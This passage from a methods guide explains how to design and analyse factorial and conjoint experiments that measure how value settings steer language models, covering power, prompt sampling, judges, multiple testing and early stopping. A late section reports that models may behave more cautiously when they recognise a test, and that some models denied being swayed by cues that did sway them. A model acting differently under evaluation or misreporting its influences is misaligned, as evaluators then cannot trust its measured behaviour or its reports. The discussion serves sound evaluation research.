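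### When one setting weakens another

Developers will often find that a candour instruction works and then ask whether adding kindness weakens it. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn calculated the sample size for this kind of follow-up on the research methods blog Data Colada. If the first experiment had *n* responses in each of two cells and the second setting removes the effect completely, a two-by-two experiment needs 2*n* responses per cell to have the same power. It also has twice as many cells, so the total quadruples, for example from 100 responses to 400. Keeping *n* responses per cell would cut the power from 80% to 51%.

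A partial reduction is harder to detect. If the second setting removes a fraction *f* of the effect, the experiment needs 2*n*/*f*² responses per cell. For a 70% reduction, this is about 4*n* per cell, or 800 responses in total. Reversals are easier to detect because *f* is greater than one. An effect that turns into its exact opposite needs only *n*/2 responses per cell.

Simonsohn also warns against claiming an interaction because an effect is significant in one condition and not in the other. Suppose raising candour adds 10 points when kindness is low and 6 when kindness is high, and each estimate has a standard error of 4. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 4 points with a standard error of 5.7, which is no evidence of an interaction.

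### Prompts are the sample

These formulas treat every response as an independent observation. A language model can answer the same prompt thousands of times, but those answers only show how it behaves on that prompt. An operator wants to know how it will behave on prompts that users haven't written yet, so the experiment needs a good sample of prompts.

The simplest approach is to run the same prompts in every cell and calculate a difference of differences for each prompt. The average over prompts is the estimated interaction. Let *m* be the number of prompts, *r* the number of responses per prompt in each of the four cells, σ the standard deviation of repeated responses, and τ the standard deviation of the true interaction from one prompt to another. Then:

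Squared standard error = (τ² + 4σ²/*r*) / *m*

More responses reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. The table shows the precision possible with 8,000 responses on a 100-point scale if τ is 10 and σ is 15. The last column is 2.8 standard errors, the smallest difference of differences that the experiment can detect with 80% power.

| Prompts | Responses per cell | Standard error | Detectable interaction |
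|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 1.57 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.20 | 3.4 |
| 400 | 5 | 0.84 | 2.3 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.0 |

With 100 prompts, even unlimited responses per prompt couldn't bring the standard error below 1. An analyst who counted only the noise between responses would calculate a standard error of 0.67 instead of 1.20, and would find a significant interaction about 27% of the time when the true average interaction was zero. Psychologists call this kind of mistake the fixed-effect fallacy. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns of a similar mistake in prompting studies, which often judge a prompt by a single response.

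By the formula, a fixed number of responses is always better spread over more prompts. But good prompts take work to write, especially conflict prompts. If adding a prompt takes *c* times as much work as collecting a response, the best number of responses per cell is (σ/τ)√*c*. With the values above and *c* = 100, this is 15.

Using the same prompts in every cell makes estimates much more precise, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. Suppose average scores within a cell vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 20. If the experimenter uses a different set of 100 prompts in each cell, with 20 responses to each prompt, the standard error is about 4.1. Using the same 100 prompts in every cell reduces it to about 1.2, with a quarter as many prompts in total.

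*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows the same benefit when comparing two models. On a coding test with 164 questions, the models' scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores which questions each model got right. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

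Evidence conflicts on how much repeated responses help. *GYROval* (2026), which concerns the cultural values of language models, calculates that going from 1 to 20 repeats raises a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), differences between tasks accounted for 59% to 95% of the variation in coding scores, and repetition can't reduce that part. Yet Wang found that noise between answers to the same question was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. This is probably because Wang compared models on the same questions, which removes most of the effect of difficulty. An interaction is also a comparison on the same prompts, so repeated responses should help more in estimating it than in estimating an average score.

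Some experimenters care only about a fixed list of prompts, such as a product's 100 most common requests. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the variance for this case, and the term for differences between prompts disappears if the experiment includes the whole list. In the example with 100 prompts and 20 responses, the standard error falls to 0.67, but the result applies only to those prompts.

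An experimenter can also collect more responses to the prompts that need them most. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divided a fixed budget this way between new tasks and repeated runs. Their confidence intervals for a model's coding score were typically 31% narrower than with random sampling. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) chose prompts as the data came in, and in one study matched the accuracy of equal allocation with a budget 81% to 88% smaller. Both methods were built for average scores or comparisons between two systems, so an experimenter would have to adapt them to measure interactions.

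An interaction averaged over many prompts is much easier to measure than the interaction on a single prompt. With *r* = 20 responses per cell, the standard error for one prompt is 2σ/√*r*, or 6.7 points, so the experiment can reliably detect only interactions of about 19 points or more. It could easily miss a failure on a particular prompt.

In a balanced design with more than two settings, *r* is the number of responses to a prompt with a given pair of levels, whatever the other settings were. The same 80 responses per prompt can therefore provide 20 for each of the four combinations of levels for every pair of settings.

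### Wordings and judges

The wording of the instructions is a sample too. If the interaction varies between wordings with a standard deviation of ω, and the experiment spreads *v* wordings evenly over the prompts, the squared standard error grows by ω²/*v*. If ω is 3, an experiment with 400 prompts, five responses per cell and one wording has a standard error of 3.1 instead of 0.84, and adding prompts cannot bring it below 3. With ten wordings, it falls to 1.3.

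In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applies this reasoning to wordings, judges, test items and repeats together. In two applications, on safety and on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they ignored some of these sources of error. Collecting more test items made the problem worse, since it narrowed the confidence interval without reducing the error from the choice of judge.

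On a safety benchmark with 141 items, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, while variation between repeated calls accounted for less than 0.5%. Going from one wording and one judge to three of each cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many calls. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would have taken 120 times as many calls and reduced the error only slightly further.

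Differences between judges may add less error to an estimated interaction than to an average score, because a judge who is equally harsh in every condition doesn't change the interaction. Disagreements about responses that combine candour with kindness can still change it. Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies everything likely to vary in practice, then calculating which additions to the design would reduce the error most. For a steering experiment, the pilot should estimate the variance of the interaction itself, because the largest source of error in an average score may cancel out of the interaction.

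### Yes-or-no outcomes

When each response either passes or fails, the noise depends on the pass rate *P*. The variance of a single result is *P*(1 − *P*), which is largest at 50%. Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta (2025), in *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response*, give a sample-size method for experiments of this kind. With equal numbers in every cell, their formula simplifies to

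*N* = 4 × (average of *P*(1 − *P*) over the cells) × ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) / effect)² + 1

For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84. Their own formula is for a one-sided test, in which *z*₁ is 1.64. The effect is on the conventional factorial scale, so a two-way interaction is half the difference of differences. If pass rates are near 50%, detecting a difference of differences of 10 percentage points takes about 3,140 responses. If pass rates average 95%, it takes about 600, but an interaction that large would then mean a threefold difference in failure rates, with 2.5% in two cells and 7.5% in the other two.

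Pashley and colleagues applied the method to a pilot study that sent emails to 96 lawyers from fictional clients. The emails varied the client's apparent race, gender and income in eight combinations, and the outcome was whether the lawyer replied. The estimated effect of race was 19 points, and the estimated interaction between gender and income was 10 points. If those estimates were correct, the pilot had a 53% chance of detecting the race effect and a 21% chance of detecting the interaction. A study would need 768 lawyers for an 80% chance of detecting both, along with a 10-point effect of gender.

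Each lawyer received only one email, which is like using a new prompt for every response. When the experiment repeats prompts, the earlier formula still works, with *P*(1 − *P*) in place of σ². At a pass rate of 50%, σ is 50 percentage points. With τ still at 10, an experiment with 400 prompts and five responses per cell can detect an interaction of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points on the graded scale. Turning graded scores into passes and failures therefore loses a lot of precision and makes sense only if the client has a threshold.

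### Power by simulation

Real experiments rarely match the formulas exactly. Scores hit a ceiling, judges decline to answer, and some prompts produce much noisier responses than others. An experimenter can include all of this in a simulation:

1. Choose a true interaction, and choose values for the variation between prompts, wordings and responses, ideally from a pilot.
2. Generate an artificial data set with the planned number of prompts and responses, including ceilings and missing scores.
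3. Analyse it exactly as the real data will be analysed, and record whether the interaction is significant.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The proportion of significant results is the power.

With 1,000 repeats, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Rerunning the simulation with the true interaction set to zero estimates the false positive rate, which should be close to 5%. If it is much higher, the analysis probably omits a source of variation.

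The MRC CBU tutorial includes code for estimating power by simulation, with an option to have the same participants tested in every cell. In its example, using the same participants raised power from about 35% to 60% for both the main effects and the interaction. Pashley and colleagues also checked their formula by simulation and got a similar sample size, 720 lawyers compared with the formula's 768.

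### Hundreds of tests

Ten value settings form 45 pairs, so measuring ten scores gives 450 two-way interactions to test. If none of them is real, testing each at the 5% level will still produce about 22 significant results on average. A report that mentioned only those results would look like strong evidence that the values conflict.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/450 ≈ 0.00011. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. To be significant, an estimate then has to be about 3.9 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. In the example with 400 prompts, the detectable interaction rises from 2.3 points to 3.9, and restoring the original sensitivity would take almost three times as much data. Many experiments on language models can collect that much. Collecting more data was harder in the lawyer study, where correcting for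 seven tests raised the required sample from 768 to 1,152. In the pilot, the correction changed the p-value for race from 0.04 to 0.29. Pashley and colleagues thought this too strict for an experiment meant to find effects worth studying further.

A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results counted as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most 0.05*k*/450, and counts the first *k* interactions as significant. If 40 pass, about two are likely to be false positives.

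*STAR* (2017) combines control of the false discovery rate with the heredity principle. In a half-fraction with six factors, it selected all the main effects and three interactions. Heredity can save power, but it is risky for values that conflict. Suppose raising kindness adds 10 points to the candour score when candour is set low and removes 10 when it is set high. Kindness then has a main effect of zero, so a strict heredity rule would exclude the interaction.

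*Valid F-screening in linear regression* (2025) shows that if an analyst tests individual pairs for interactions only when an overall test is significant, the later tests are invalid without a special adjustment. It also shows that the usual corrections for multiple testing don't fix this. Reporting every individual result, whatever the overall test shows, avoids the problem.

Shrinkage reduces overestimation of the largest interactions. The analyst assumes the 450 true interactions are spread around zero with some standard deviation *s*, estimates *s* from the data, and multiplies each estimate by *s*²/(*s*² + SE²), where SE is its standard error. If *s* is 1 and the standard error is 0.84, an estimated interaction of 4 points shrinks to about 2.4. This usually makes the estimates more accurate as a group, but it can hide a rare, severe conflict. A "spike-and-slab" model, like the one in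 *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), handles such conflicts better. It assumes most effects are zero and a few are large, so it shrinks small estimates heavily and large ones much less. The published version imposes strict heredity, which an experimenter studying conflicts would want to remove.

Pre-registration means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. For a steering experiment, the plan should name the interactions of main interest, the scale, the correction for multiple tests and the stopping rule. Muralidharan and colleagues also recommend stating the power to detect interactions. Testing five suspected conflicts instead of 450 possible ones makes the correction much milder. Experimenters can still explore the rest, as long as they report which results were exploratory.

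Unlike most field experiments, experiments on language models can easily be repeated on new prompts, which provides a further safeguard against false positives. If exploration produces 22 false positives, a second test of those pairs on new prompts would leave about one. New responses to the original prompts would not be enough, because an unusual set of prompts could produce the same false interaction twice.

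### Dropping interactions that are not significant

Analysts often test an interaction, find that it isn't significant, remove it from the regression and report the main effects. Muralidharan and colleagues explain why this is misleading. With 0/1 coding, the full regression for two treatments is

Y = β₀ + β₁T₁ + β₂T₂ + β₁₂T₁T₂

where β₁ is the effect of the first treatment when the second is absent. If the analyst leaves out the last term, the coefficient for the first treatment becomes β₁ + β₁₂*p*, where *p* is the share of the sample that received the second. In the candour example, averaged over tradition, β₁ is 56 and β₁₂ is −32. With half the responses at high kindness, the shorter regression gives 40. This is a correct average. The mistake is to present it as the effect of candour in a product that leaves kindness low.

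Leaving the interaction out of the regression is risky even when a test finds it non-significant, because most experiments have too little power to detect it. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, the first treatment had no effect by itself, but there was an interaction of 0.1 standard deviations. The regression without the interaction found a significant effect of the first treatment 13% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Testing for the interaction first barely lowered this rate, because the test rarely detected it.

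Of 27 factorial field experiments published in five leading economics journals from 2007 to 2017, 19 left interactions out of their main analysis. Muralidharan and colleagues reanalyzed the 15 of these with available data. When they included the interactions, 29 of the 55 results that had been significant at the 5% level no longer were, and about a quarter of all the estimates changed sign. Only 3.6% of the interactions were significant, so researchers who kept only those that passed a preliminary significance test would have dropped nearly all of them.

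Some of the lost significance is due to lower precision rather than error. In a balanced two-by-two experiment, the standard error is about 1.4 times as large for the effect at the baseline as for the average effect. A result 2.5 standard errors from zero would therefore fall to about 1.8, even if the estimate didn't change. The changes of sign may also be partly noise. The original claims are still unsupported, because a study shouldn't report an effect at the baseline if it can't measure that effect.

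Muralidharan and colleagues recommend always reporting the full regression. For new experiments in which only the main effects matter, they suggest leaving the combined cell empty and using its observations in the other cells. That is sound advice for someone choosing between two policies, but a client who wants both candour and kindness needs data from the combined cell.

### Stopping early

If an experimenter checks the results as they come in and stops as soon as an interaction is significant, ordinary tests will produce far too many false positives. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, simulated a survey in which no attribute had any effect and tested one attribute after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The ordinary test gave a significant result at some point in about 35% of the simulations.

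Their solution uses a running measure of evidence called an e-process. It works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. However long the game lasts, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. In the same way, if there is no effect, the e-process has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the researcher looks. In large samples, the measure for a single effect is approximately

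E = √(λ/(λ + *G*)) × exp(½*t*² × *G*/(λ + *G*))

where *G* is the number of respondents so far, *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, and λ is a constant that the researcher must choose in advance. The constant determines the sample size at which the method is most sensitive. The guarantee is approximate, like that of most standard tests, but in the simulations the false positive rate stayed below 5%.

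The drawback of the new intervals is a stricter threshold. With λ tuned to the planned sample size, an estimate at that sample size has to be about 3.0 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, for the interval to exclude zero. In a real survey of 18,021 Europeans about asylum seekers, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, and the new intervals did so for 20.

In return, researchers can detect large effects with much less data. One effect in the survey crossed the threshold after about 400 respondents, and another took about 5,800. Stopping early reduces the sample by more than 20% on average if the true effect is 25% larger than researchers planned for, and by close to 65% if it is twice as large as planned.

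Molitor and colleagues mainly studied the effects of single attributes averaged over the others, but their method also covers interactions. In a steering experiment, prompts take the place of respondents. The experimenter should run each prompt in every cell before updating the evidence, and go through the prompts in random order. If all the medical prompts came first, for example, the experiment might stop before it reached any others.

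Monitoring many interactions at once still requires a correction. For 450 tests, the Bonferroni correction raises the e-value threshold from 20 to 9,000. A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg method for e-values is less strict and remains valid however the tests depend on one another, which is useful when the same responses provide all ten scores. The method ranks the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th e-value is at least 9,000/*k*.

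Stopping at the first significant result can leave the size of an interaction very uncertain. Molitor and colleagues therefore also describe a rule that stops the experiment when the interval around the estimated interaction is narrow enough, whether or not it includes zero. This rule suits a developer who wants to show that an interaction is negligible, since an experiment that runs until the result is significant might never stop.

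## Known problems of conjoint analysis and how they carry over to models

Political scientists and market researchers use conjoint analysis to run large factorial experiments on people, and they have found many ways the results can be misread. Most of these problems also arise with language models, though some are much easier to fix.

### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people judge profiles whose attributes the researcher varies at random. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2013) set out the approach most political scientists now follow. In one of its experiments, 311 Americans each saw six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates who differed in religion, income, age and five other attributes. They chose one candidate from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. The attributes could be combined into 186,624 different candidates,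 far more than the respondents could judge, so the analysis averages over them.

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the effect of changing one attribute, averaged over everything else that varies. For a change from level *a*₀ to level *a*₁ it is

AMCE = Σ [Y(*a*₁, *r*, *o*) − Y(*a*₀, *r*, *o*)] × Pr(*r*, *o*)

Here *r* is the rest of the candidate's attributes, *o* is the opponent, and Y is the share of respondents who choose the candidate. The sum covers every combination of *r* and *o*, each weighted by how often it occurs. A steering experiment that scores one response at a time has no opponent, so the AMCE of a setting is its main effect, with the other settings weighted by how common they are.

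The AMCE is easy to misread because it averages over all opponents, including those with the same value of the attribute. Suppose women win 60% of their contests against men, and half of all opponents are women. Women win 50% of their contests against other women, so they win 55% overall, while men win 45%. The AMCE of being a woman is therefore 10 points, although women beat men by 20 points in direct contests.

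The estimate assumes that the researcher randomised the attributes, that earlier pairs don't affect later answers (no carryover), and that a profile's position on the screen doesn't matter. The design guarantees the randomisation. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest checking for carryover by comparing answers to the first pair with answers to later pairs.

### Which combinations the average covers

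An AMCE can change when the mix of other attributes changes, even if nobody's preferences change. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed articles published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018. In 88% of them, the researchers made every level of every attribute equally likely, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice of distribution.

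Giving every attribute level the same probability can produce unrealistic candidates. In a study of gender by Ono and Burden, two thirds of the hypothetical Republicans were neutral on abortion or supported abortion rights, compared with only three of 296 real Republican legislators. The study found that women running for Congress had a disadvantage of just 0.09 percentage points. When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the profiles to match real members of the 115th Congress, women had a disadvantage of 1.98 points with the Republican mix of attributes and an advantage of 5.69 points with the Democratic mix.

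These figures are less certain than their narrow confidence intervals suggest, because they come from simulated experiments based on a regression fitted to the original answers. Reweighting the original data directly, for congressional and presidential candidates together, gave intervals that included zero for both parties. The general point doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though. For presidential candidates, the effect of gender hardly interacted with other attributes, and reweighting made little difference.

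The same thing happens with value settings. With −1/+1 coding and only two-way interactions, the average effect of raising candour is

2 × (β_A + Σ β_AB *m*_B)

where *m*_B is the share of requests that set value B high minus the share that set it low. Suppose the coefficient for candour is 20, and candour has an interaction of −2 with each of nine other values. If every level is equally common, raising candour adds 40 points. If 90% of users want each of the other values high, it adds only 2 × (20 − 9 × 2 × 0.8) = 11.2 points. Each interaction is small, but together they remove most of the effect. De la Cuesta and colleagues found something similar in the gender study, where many attributes each contributed a little to the change.

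An experimenter who used equal probabilities can reweight the results afterwards, but this loses a lot of precision. If each response has weight *w*, the effective sample size is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². Reweighting 12,800 responses to match the users above gives an effective sample size of only about 150. Fitting a regression with all the two-way interactions loses much less precision, if higher-order interactions are negligible.

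Drawing the settings from the expected mix of requests from the start is more efficient. A developer can estimate that mix from existing system prompts, or try several plausible mixes if the product is new. But the experiment will then rarely test unusual combinations, which the universal claim also covers.

### Direction and intensity

A positive AMCE doesn't mean that most people prefer the attribute. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that it can even point the opposite way from the majority. Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, a talk on the dispute, reproduces their example of five voters who rank four candidates:

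| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Republican man | Democratic woman |
| 2 | Republican woman | Republican woman |
| 3 | Democratic man | Democratic man |
| 4 | Democratic woman | Republican man |

The AMCE combines how many people prefer something with how strongly they prefer it, so it can be negative for a feature that most voters prefer. Three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party, but they care mostly about party and use gender only to break ties. The other two voters put every woman above every man. Over all six possible contests, the two male candidates win 14 of the 30 votes and the two female candidates win 16, so the AMCE of being a man is −2/30, or −1/15.

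Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied that this is what election researchers usually need. The AMCE is an attribute's average effect on a candidate's share of the vote, and a strong preference affects more votes than a weak one. Imai concluded that the two sides agreed about what the AMCE measures and disagreed only about whether it is useful for studying elections. He also pointed out that the dispute disappears without interactions among the attributes or between attributes and respondents.

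For a steered model, prompts take the place of voters. Suppose raising the candour setting adds 30 points to the candour score on 40% of prompts and removes 10 points on the other 60%. The average effect is +6 points, even though raising the setting lowers the score on most prompts.

The share of prompts on which a setting backfires is easier to estimate than the share of voters who prefer men. Each voter judges only a few of the possible candidates, so researchers have to model the missing preferences or report only bounds on the share. A model, however, can answer the same prompt many times at both settings. The raw share of negative estimates will still be misleading if each prompt has few responses. If the true effect is +6 on every prompt and each estimate has a standard error of 6, about 16% of the estimates will be negative by chance.

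Reversals occur in practice. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked five families of models which of two groups of people to save, then added a short cue in favour of one group or the other. The cues changed the rate of choosing a group by 15 percentage points on average, but 17.7% of the statistically significant changes went against the cue. That share was 75% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, while DeepSeek V3.2 almost never went against the cue. Averaging over the models would hide this difference.

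The models also moved further in one direction than the other. In 44% of the conditions where a model had no detectable preference before the cue, there was a significant difference between how far it moved in each direction. A test that only pushes a value upwards would miss this.

### When the average is close to zero

Researchers often take a precise AMCE near zero as proof that an attribute doesn't matter. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, point out that positive and negative effects can cancel, so such an estimate shows only that the average effect is small. They offer a test of whether an attribute matters at all.

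To apply their test to a steering experiment, the experimenter could train a machine learning algorithm to predict candour scores from all the settings and measure how much the tradition setting contributes to the predictions. The experimenter would then replace the tradition settings with new random draws, made by the same rule as the originals, and repeat the training and measurement. If tradition has no effect of any kind, the real settings are just another random draw. If the real data give a higher measure than all of 999 redrawn versions, the p-value is 1/1,000. If the experiment uses the same prompts in every cell, the redraws must preserve that arrangement.

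With this method, Ham and colleagues found that gender did affect choices between congressional candidates in the Ono and Burden study, even though its AMCE was near zero. They also adapted the test to detect carryover, fatigue and profile-order effects. The test doesn't measure the size or direction of an effect, so it works best as a first check before concluding that two values are independent.

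### Comparing one model with another

Researchers often compare the AMCEs of two groups of people, such as liberals and conservatives, and treat the difference as a difference in preferences. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley showed in 2020 that this can be wrong because every AMCE is measured from a reference level, and the groups may already differ at that level. Comparisons between models have the same problem, as these invented candour scores show:

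| Candour setting | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 20 |
| Neutral | 40 | 60 |
| High | 70 | 70 |

Both models score 70 when asked for high candour. This is 30 points above the neutral setting in model 1 and 10 points above it in model 2, so model 1 looks easier to steer. But it is 30 points above the low setting in model 1 and 50 points above it in model 2, so model 2 looks easier to steer when low is the baseline.

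The usual solution is to report the marginal mean, which is the average score at each level without subtracting a reference. An AMCE is the difference between two marginal means. A client who wants candid answers needs the marginal mean at the high setting. A developer who wants to know how much an instruction changes a model's behaviour still needs the difference, and should state the reference level. Marginal means also depend on the mix of the other settings, so both models have to be tested with the same mix.

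*Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (Wang, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes the other part of Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley's advice, which is to test whether the groups differ at all before interpreting particular differences. The analyst fits one regression in which the settings have the same effects in every group and another in which the effects can differ, then uses an F-test to check whether the second fits significantly better. This test can produce too many false positives when there are many attributes and the sample is small. When testing models, collecting more responses helps with this problem, but only if the analysis treats prompts, not single responses, as the sample.

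### Errors in the answers

People are inconsistent in conjoint experiments. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight well-known studies in surveys with 9,472 respondents. When the same person saw an identical pair of profiles twice, moments apart, the two choices matched only about 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

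They model this as swapping error, where a respondent prefers one profile but reports the other with probability τ. In the simplest case, τ is the same for everyone and each answer is wrong independently. Two answers then match with probability (1 − τ)² + τ², and a match rate of 75% implies that τ is about 0.15. The reported share is

Observed share = τ + (1 − 2τ) × true share

Differences between shares therefore shrink by a factor of 1 − 2τ, here about 0.71. A true effect of 10 points appears as 7.

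An error rate that varies between conditions can create false effects as well as shrink real ones. Suppose 70% of respondents truly prefer a candidate in each of two conditions, but the error rate is 5% in one and 25% in the other. The observed shares are 68% and 60%, and the difference comes entirely from the unequal error rates. Clayton and colleagues report that correcting for measurement error often strengthens results but sometimes weakens them or reverses their direction.

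A model's inconsistency is part of the behaviour being measured, whereas a survey respondent's is usually treated as measurement error. If a model answers a prompt candidly 70% of the time, its users will also get candid answers 70% of the time. The closest equivalent to swapping error, where a respondent mistakenly picks the option they like less, is a judge model that wrongly passes or fails a response. If it misjudges 15% of the responses that should pass and 15% of those that should fail in every cell, measured interactions in the pass rate shrink by about 30%, and detecting them takes roughly twice as much data.

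### Forced choices and rankings

Most conjoint experiments make respondents choose between two profiles, even if they like both or neither. With more than two profiles, a single choice also doesn't show how the respondent would rank the others. In *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) asked respondents to rank the profiles instead. A ranking of *K* profiles contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four profiles give six.

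In their first study, some respondents chose between two profiles in six rounds, while others ranked three profiles in four rounds. Everyone saw 12 profiles, but the rankings gave standard errors about 12% smaller. Ranking six profiles at a time cut standard errors by up to 55%. The researchers recommend ranking four at a time for most studies because longer rankings are harder to do consistently. Ranking also assumes that a person's order for two profiles doesn't depend on which others are present. With six profiles, the researchers detected violations of this assumption in fewer than 25% of cases, and excluding the respondents who violated it barely changed the results.

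In a two-by-two experiment, a judge model could rank the four responses to a prompt, one from each cell. The ranking can reveal a crossover interaction but not its size, because ranks don't show how far apart the responses are.

Choices and rankings also can't show whether any response was good enough. If all four answers to a request for high candour are evasive, the judge will still put one of them first. A test of whether a model meets its targets therefore needs scores on a fixed scale, perhaps with rankings as a check.

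### More attributes at once

Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, argue that conjoint experiments exaggerate effects because they direct people's attention to a few attributes. In their theory, a person's opinion of a candidate is

V = α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + α_K*u*_K

where *u* is the person's opinion of each attribute and the weights α add up to 1. If the weights are equal, each attribute counts for a half when there are two and a tenth when there are ten. The weights can also change with context, because an unusually striking attribute draws attention away from the others. This can change which attribute matters most or even reverse an effect. Fu and Li tested the theory on existing data and new experiments, and report that effects shrink or reverse as the number of attributes grows, as they predicted.

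Limited attention is only one possible explanation for such changes. De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed a study in which voters saw different amounts of information about candidates. Sharing the voter's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 62 percentage points when each other attribute appeared 20% of the time, and by 38 points when each appeared 80% of the time. About 18 points of this 24-point drop came from showing voters the candidates' positions on abortion and government spending. Voters had probably been using party to guess those positions when they couldn't see them.

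Both explanations could apply to language models. Harada and colleagues found that instructions can become much harder to follow when a prompt contains several. A model may also treat one setting as a clue to values that the prompt doesn't mention. If it takes a request for tradition as a sign that the user wants formality and deference, the tradition setting will seem to have less effect once the prompt sets formality and deference separately.

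An effect measured with two value settings in the prompt may not hold with ten. The experimenter can check this by varying how many values the prompt mentions. The number of values mentioned is a separate factor from whether each value is set high or low, since a prompt that asks for low kindness still mentions kindness.

### Order and carryover

Experimenters can eliminate carryover between tasks by sending each prompt to the model in a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Fatigue and comparisons with earlier prompts then don't affect the responses, so there is no need to limit each "respondent" to a few tasks. Carryover returns if the experimenter puts several tasks in one conversation to save money, or asks a judge to score a batch of responses together. If a product is used for long conversations, its operator also needs to measure carryover.

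Position effects can remain even when each question is asked in a separate call. The order of the value instructions can matter, and so can the order of the options when a model chooses between two. Hainmueller and colleagues randomised the order of attributes between respondents but kept it fixed for each respondent to make the task easier. This isn't necessary with a model, so the order can be randomised for every call.

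Blandfort and colleagues showed models each comparison eight times, four times in each order. The results for each order are worth checking separately, because a model that always picks option A will choose each group half the time and look neutral on average.

### Implausible combinations and test recognition

Conjoint researchers often exclude profiles that make no sense. In a study of attitudes to immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues described hypothetical immigrants as fleeing persecution only if they came from countries where that was plausible, such as Iraq or Sudan, and as doctors or research scientists only if they had at least two years of college. Such rules make the attributes dependent on each other, which the analysis has to account for. For example, the effect of being a doctor is undefined for immigrants without a college education.

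The case for excluding combinations is much weaker for value settings. A person can't be a doctor without training, but plenty of people combine values that rarely go together, as the work on incongruous personas showed. Models also had the most trouble expressing these combinations, so removing them would make a model look more steerable than it is. It makes sense to exclude a cell only if its instructions contradict each other on every prompt, and any exclusion should be reported.

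Unusual combinations of settings could also lead a model to recognise that it is being tested, as could a question about whom a self-driving car should hit. If the model then behaves more carefully than it would with a real user, the results won't apply to the product. Conjoint researchers don't have this problem because people in a survey always know that they are taking part in a study, whereas a model may treat a request as real.

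A model's reaction to being tested could create a false interaction between two values. Suppose a model responds more cautiously when a prompt looks like a test, and only the combination of high candour and high tradition makes the prompt look like one. Its candour score will drop in that cell, even though the two values don't conflict. Randomising the settings doesn't help, because the settings themselves make the prompt look like a test.

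Experimenters can look for effects of test recognition by making realism a factor. They can place the same value settings in a bare list of instructions and in a system prompt like those real businesses use, and compare the interactions. If an interaction appears only with the bare list, test recognition is one possible reason, but the two prompts also differ in wording and length.

Asking the model whether it noticed anything is a weaker check. Blandfort and colleagues asked models afterwards whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them. In 78% of the cases they examined where a cue had significantly backfired, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. Noticing a cue is different from recognising a test, but the result is a reason to distrust models' reports of what influences their behaviour.

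### The Moral Machine with models as subjects

Several researchers have run conjoint experiments in which a model makes the choices. Many use the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should save. It measures the AMCEs of nine factors, including age, social status and the number of people saved.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave up to 10,000 of these dilemmas to each of 75 model configurations and reduced each model's nine AMCEs to a single number, their straight-line distance from the human averages. This distance was about 21% smaller on average for a model with ten times as many parameters, and size explained about half the variation in the logarithm of the distance. The sizes of commercial models were third-party estimates.

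A single distance discards most of what a conjoint experiment can reveal. A model that differs from people by 0.1 on each of the nine factors has the same distance, 0.3, as a model that matches people on eight factors and differs by 0.3 on the ninth. The AMCEs also average over the other factors, so the distance can't show whether a model combines moral considerations as people do. Two models could have identical AMCEs even if one always valued the young over the old and the other did so only when the young were crossing legally, provided the average effects were equal.

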